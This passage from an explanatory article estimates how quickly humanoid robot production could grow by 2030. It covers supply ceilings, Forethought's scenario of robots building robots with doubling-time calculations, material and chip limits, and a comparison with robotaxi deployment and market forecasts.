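Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect current plans to quadruple output by 2030 and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Allowing for the time needed to build factories and expand supply, they give these ceilings for yearly humanoid production at the end of 2030.

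| Humanoids a year | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if suppliers expand aggressively and factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Would require unusual luck, and probably simple hands |

Ten million robots working around the clock, each as productive per hour as a person, could do the work of about 30 million people on ordinary shifts. Billions of people do physical work, so humans would still do most of it in the first few years, even if the expansion were very successful.

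### Robots that build robots

The research organisation Forethought examined the feedback that Denain and Rivière set aside. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI-directed robots can do every physical job, including making robots and the factories that make them. Robots then build more robots, so their number grows exponentially. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology the number could double in about a year, compared with six years for the last doubling of the world's robots.

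One way it gets to a year is by asking how fast factories could reproduce themselves.

*Doubling time = value of the factories and machines ÷ value they produce in a year*

American manufacturing produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital. If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Forethought thinks that good AI management could make this two to four times faster and that other adjustments roughly cancel out, so it estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

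The other way is to estimate how soon a humanoid could earn back the cost of building it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive per hour as an average worker, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. Building new factories quickly, instead of renting space, would lengthen this to one or two years. AI that replaces engineers and managers could then halve the cost and bring the doubling time back to about a year.

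Today's robots fall far short of what the second calculation assumes. At half a person's hourly output, a robot that worked day and night would do the work of one and a half people, worth $60,000. That would lengthen the five months to 20, not counting the extra factory costs.

The one-year figure holds only if robots can do all the physical work, AI directs them as well as the best workers, and nearly everything they make goes into further growth. Owners would have to keep reinvesting instead of selling robots to clean houses, which might happen in a race between countries but is hard to imagine in an ordinary market. Forethought expects the first real-world doublings to take longer, "a few years, rather than months or decades".

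Shortages of raw materials could limit how fast robots are built. *The Industrial Explosion* argues in a footnote that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. That is less reassuring about a doubling every year than about the long run, since substitution and new mines take time.

Advanced chips may be a tighter limit. One reader, commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a later analysis of maximum growth rates, suggested that doubling chip production every year could be difficult with current technology, but doubted that this would prevent fast growth overall. Forethought concedes that if one kind of machine stays expensive, it could hold back everything else. Reducers might do this at first, though robots that could do all physical work could presumably make reducers too.

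Forethought's argument therefore applies mainly after robots have become as capable as people. It gives no reason to expect that to happen soon.

### Ninety million cars a year

In 2015, factory capacity would have been a poor guide to how quickly robotaxis would spread. Carmakers already had the factories, suppliers and workers to make tens of millions a year. Yet Waymo's entire fleet of about 4,500 equals less than half an hour of the world's car production, and it was doubling only about every 23 months.

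The self-driving industry as a whole always had enough cars, although a single company can run short of the particular vehicle it has chosen, as Waymo may have done with the Ojai. The industry lacked software that could drive the cars safely, permission to operate in some places, and enough riders at a profitable fare.

Robot makers, unlike carmakers, don't already produce millions of suitable machines for other customers. If software that could do any warehouse job appeared tomorrow, the world would have fewer than 100,000 recent humanoids to run it on, and many of them would be too small for the work. Limited production could then hold back robot deployment for several years, which it never did for robotaxis.

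Market researchers don't expect that situation by 2030. In April, IDC forecast that makers would ship over 510,000 humanoids in 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026), and by October it had raised this to over 750,000. Even the higher forecast is half the lowest number that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable. Agility plans to have about 7,000 Digits at work in 2030. A single factory the size of its current one could build that many in about a year if it reached its production target.
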